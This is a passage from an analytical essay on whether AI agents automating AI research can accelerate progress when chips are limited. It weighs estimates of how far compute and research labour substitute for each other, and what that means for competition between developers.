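| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

If ρ is −1, output cannot exceed 2 even with unlimited labour, but if ρ is 0.5, a hundred times the labour gives about thirty times the output.

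The three versions give almost the same result at 2.5 times the labour, which is roughly where Kwa puts Anthropic, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers all three. The acceleration so far therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of chips will stop the loop. The versions differ clearly only when agents supply ten or a hundred times as much labour as people did.

### Two answers from the same data

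Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way companies responded to prices. If computation can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to salaries:

ln(*K* / *L*) = σ × ln(*w* / *r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computation. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result was σ = 2.58, which makes computation and labour strong substitutes. At that value, halving the price of computation leads a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher.

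Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computation. A test close to the scale of the newest models gets more expensive as those models grow, so a company can have far more chips than before and still run no more of these tests. Whitfill and Wu defined the number of near-frontier experiments as

*E* = *x* × (research computation / training computation)

where *x* is larger if small experiments predict the results of large ones. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

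Much of this contradiction may come from missing data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The ratio also fits poorly with the finding that OpenAI used most of its research computation for experiments that year. But the first estimate has a problem too, because accounting for the size of training runs changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computation were the right measure.

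### Can better research replace chips?

The researcher Tom Davidson, whose summary of the debate is cited by Whitfill and Wu, is among those who doubt that a limited supply of chips will hold back automated research for long. They generally argue that better researchers get more from the chips they have by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and finding more efficient methods.

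Smaller experiments could save the most computation. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-size result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant *x*, however large, doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, agents would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. The evidence from reinforcement learning isn't encouraging. ScaleRL's forecasts didn't reach far beyond the computation already used, and a small test would have rejected its longer outputs, which improved results only in large runs.

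Agents may be getting better at choosing experiments. When Anthropic tested Claude on difficult decisions from real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, choosing well enough to make it two in ten produces as many improvements as doubling the chips used for experiments. This gain is limited, because even perfect choices would produce only as many improvements as having ten times the chips.

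More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Moonshot's 2.5-fold efficiency gain in pretraining should apply to its tests as well as its final runs. Whitfill and Wu respond that an efficiency gain raises the effective compute used to train the newest models as much as it raises the effective compute available for experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. This objection is weaker for a developer that is catching up, because the developer can use the gain to run more tests instead of training a larger final model.

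The most recent estimate adds another limit, which is that agents need chips to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This takes fast progress on two measures:

- **Capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If this stops rising, the tasks left to people hold everything up.
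- **Efficiency**, the amount of research that agents do per chip. If this stops rising, automating more tasks only spreads the same agents more thinly.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency. The return for efficiency is the number of times output per chip doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A return below 1 means each round of progress supports less research than the next round needs. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is just above the threshold. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. It did so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

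Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If those are also scarce, 49% is too high.

### Which developer gains

The main question for competition between developers is whether good agents can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose two developers have equally good agents, but one has twice as many chips. The developer with more chips can run twice as many experiments (*K* = 2 against 1) and twice as much agent labour (*L* = 20 against 10), which doubles its research output relative to the other's in all three versions of the production function.

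If computation and labour are substitutes, with ρ at 0.5, the smaller developer can catch up by making its agents 2.4 times as productive per chip. As ρ approaches 0, the agents must be four times as productive. If the two inputs are complements, with ρ at −1, the larger developer's output is 3.6 and the smaller one's can't exceed 2, however good its agents are. The smaller developer could move some chips from agents to experiments, but so could the larger one. Better agents can therefore make up for fewer chips if the inputs are substitutes, but if they are complements, who benefits from automated research depends on who has more chips.

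For coding agents, research labour and compute seem more likely to be complements than substitutes as automation advances. Agents make research labour cheap, but the most important experiments, long reinforcement learning runs on difficult tasks, are hard to shrink. Better agents would then make a large cluster more valuable.

A lead also grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic sell Codex and Claude Code, so other developers can use agents almost as good as the ones the two companies use, except for unreleased models. If everyone speeds up equally, leads get shorter in time, because a rival three months behind that doubles its pace can cover the same ground in six weeks.

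If the leader works at twice the old pace and the rival at one and a half times, the gap grows by six months of old-pace progress every year. A lead of three months at the old pace would grow to 18 months in two and a half years, and the rival would need a year to close it. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which might suggest such a difference in pace. But METR also thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

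No company yet appears to have a runaway lead on coding benchmarks, since first place has changed hands and SpaceXAI has narrowed its gap with the leaders. But Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research as recently as February, so agent-led research contributed little to most of the models in those comparisons.
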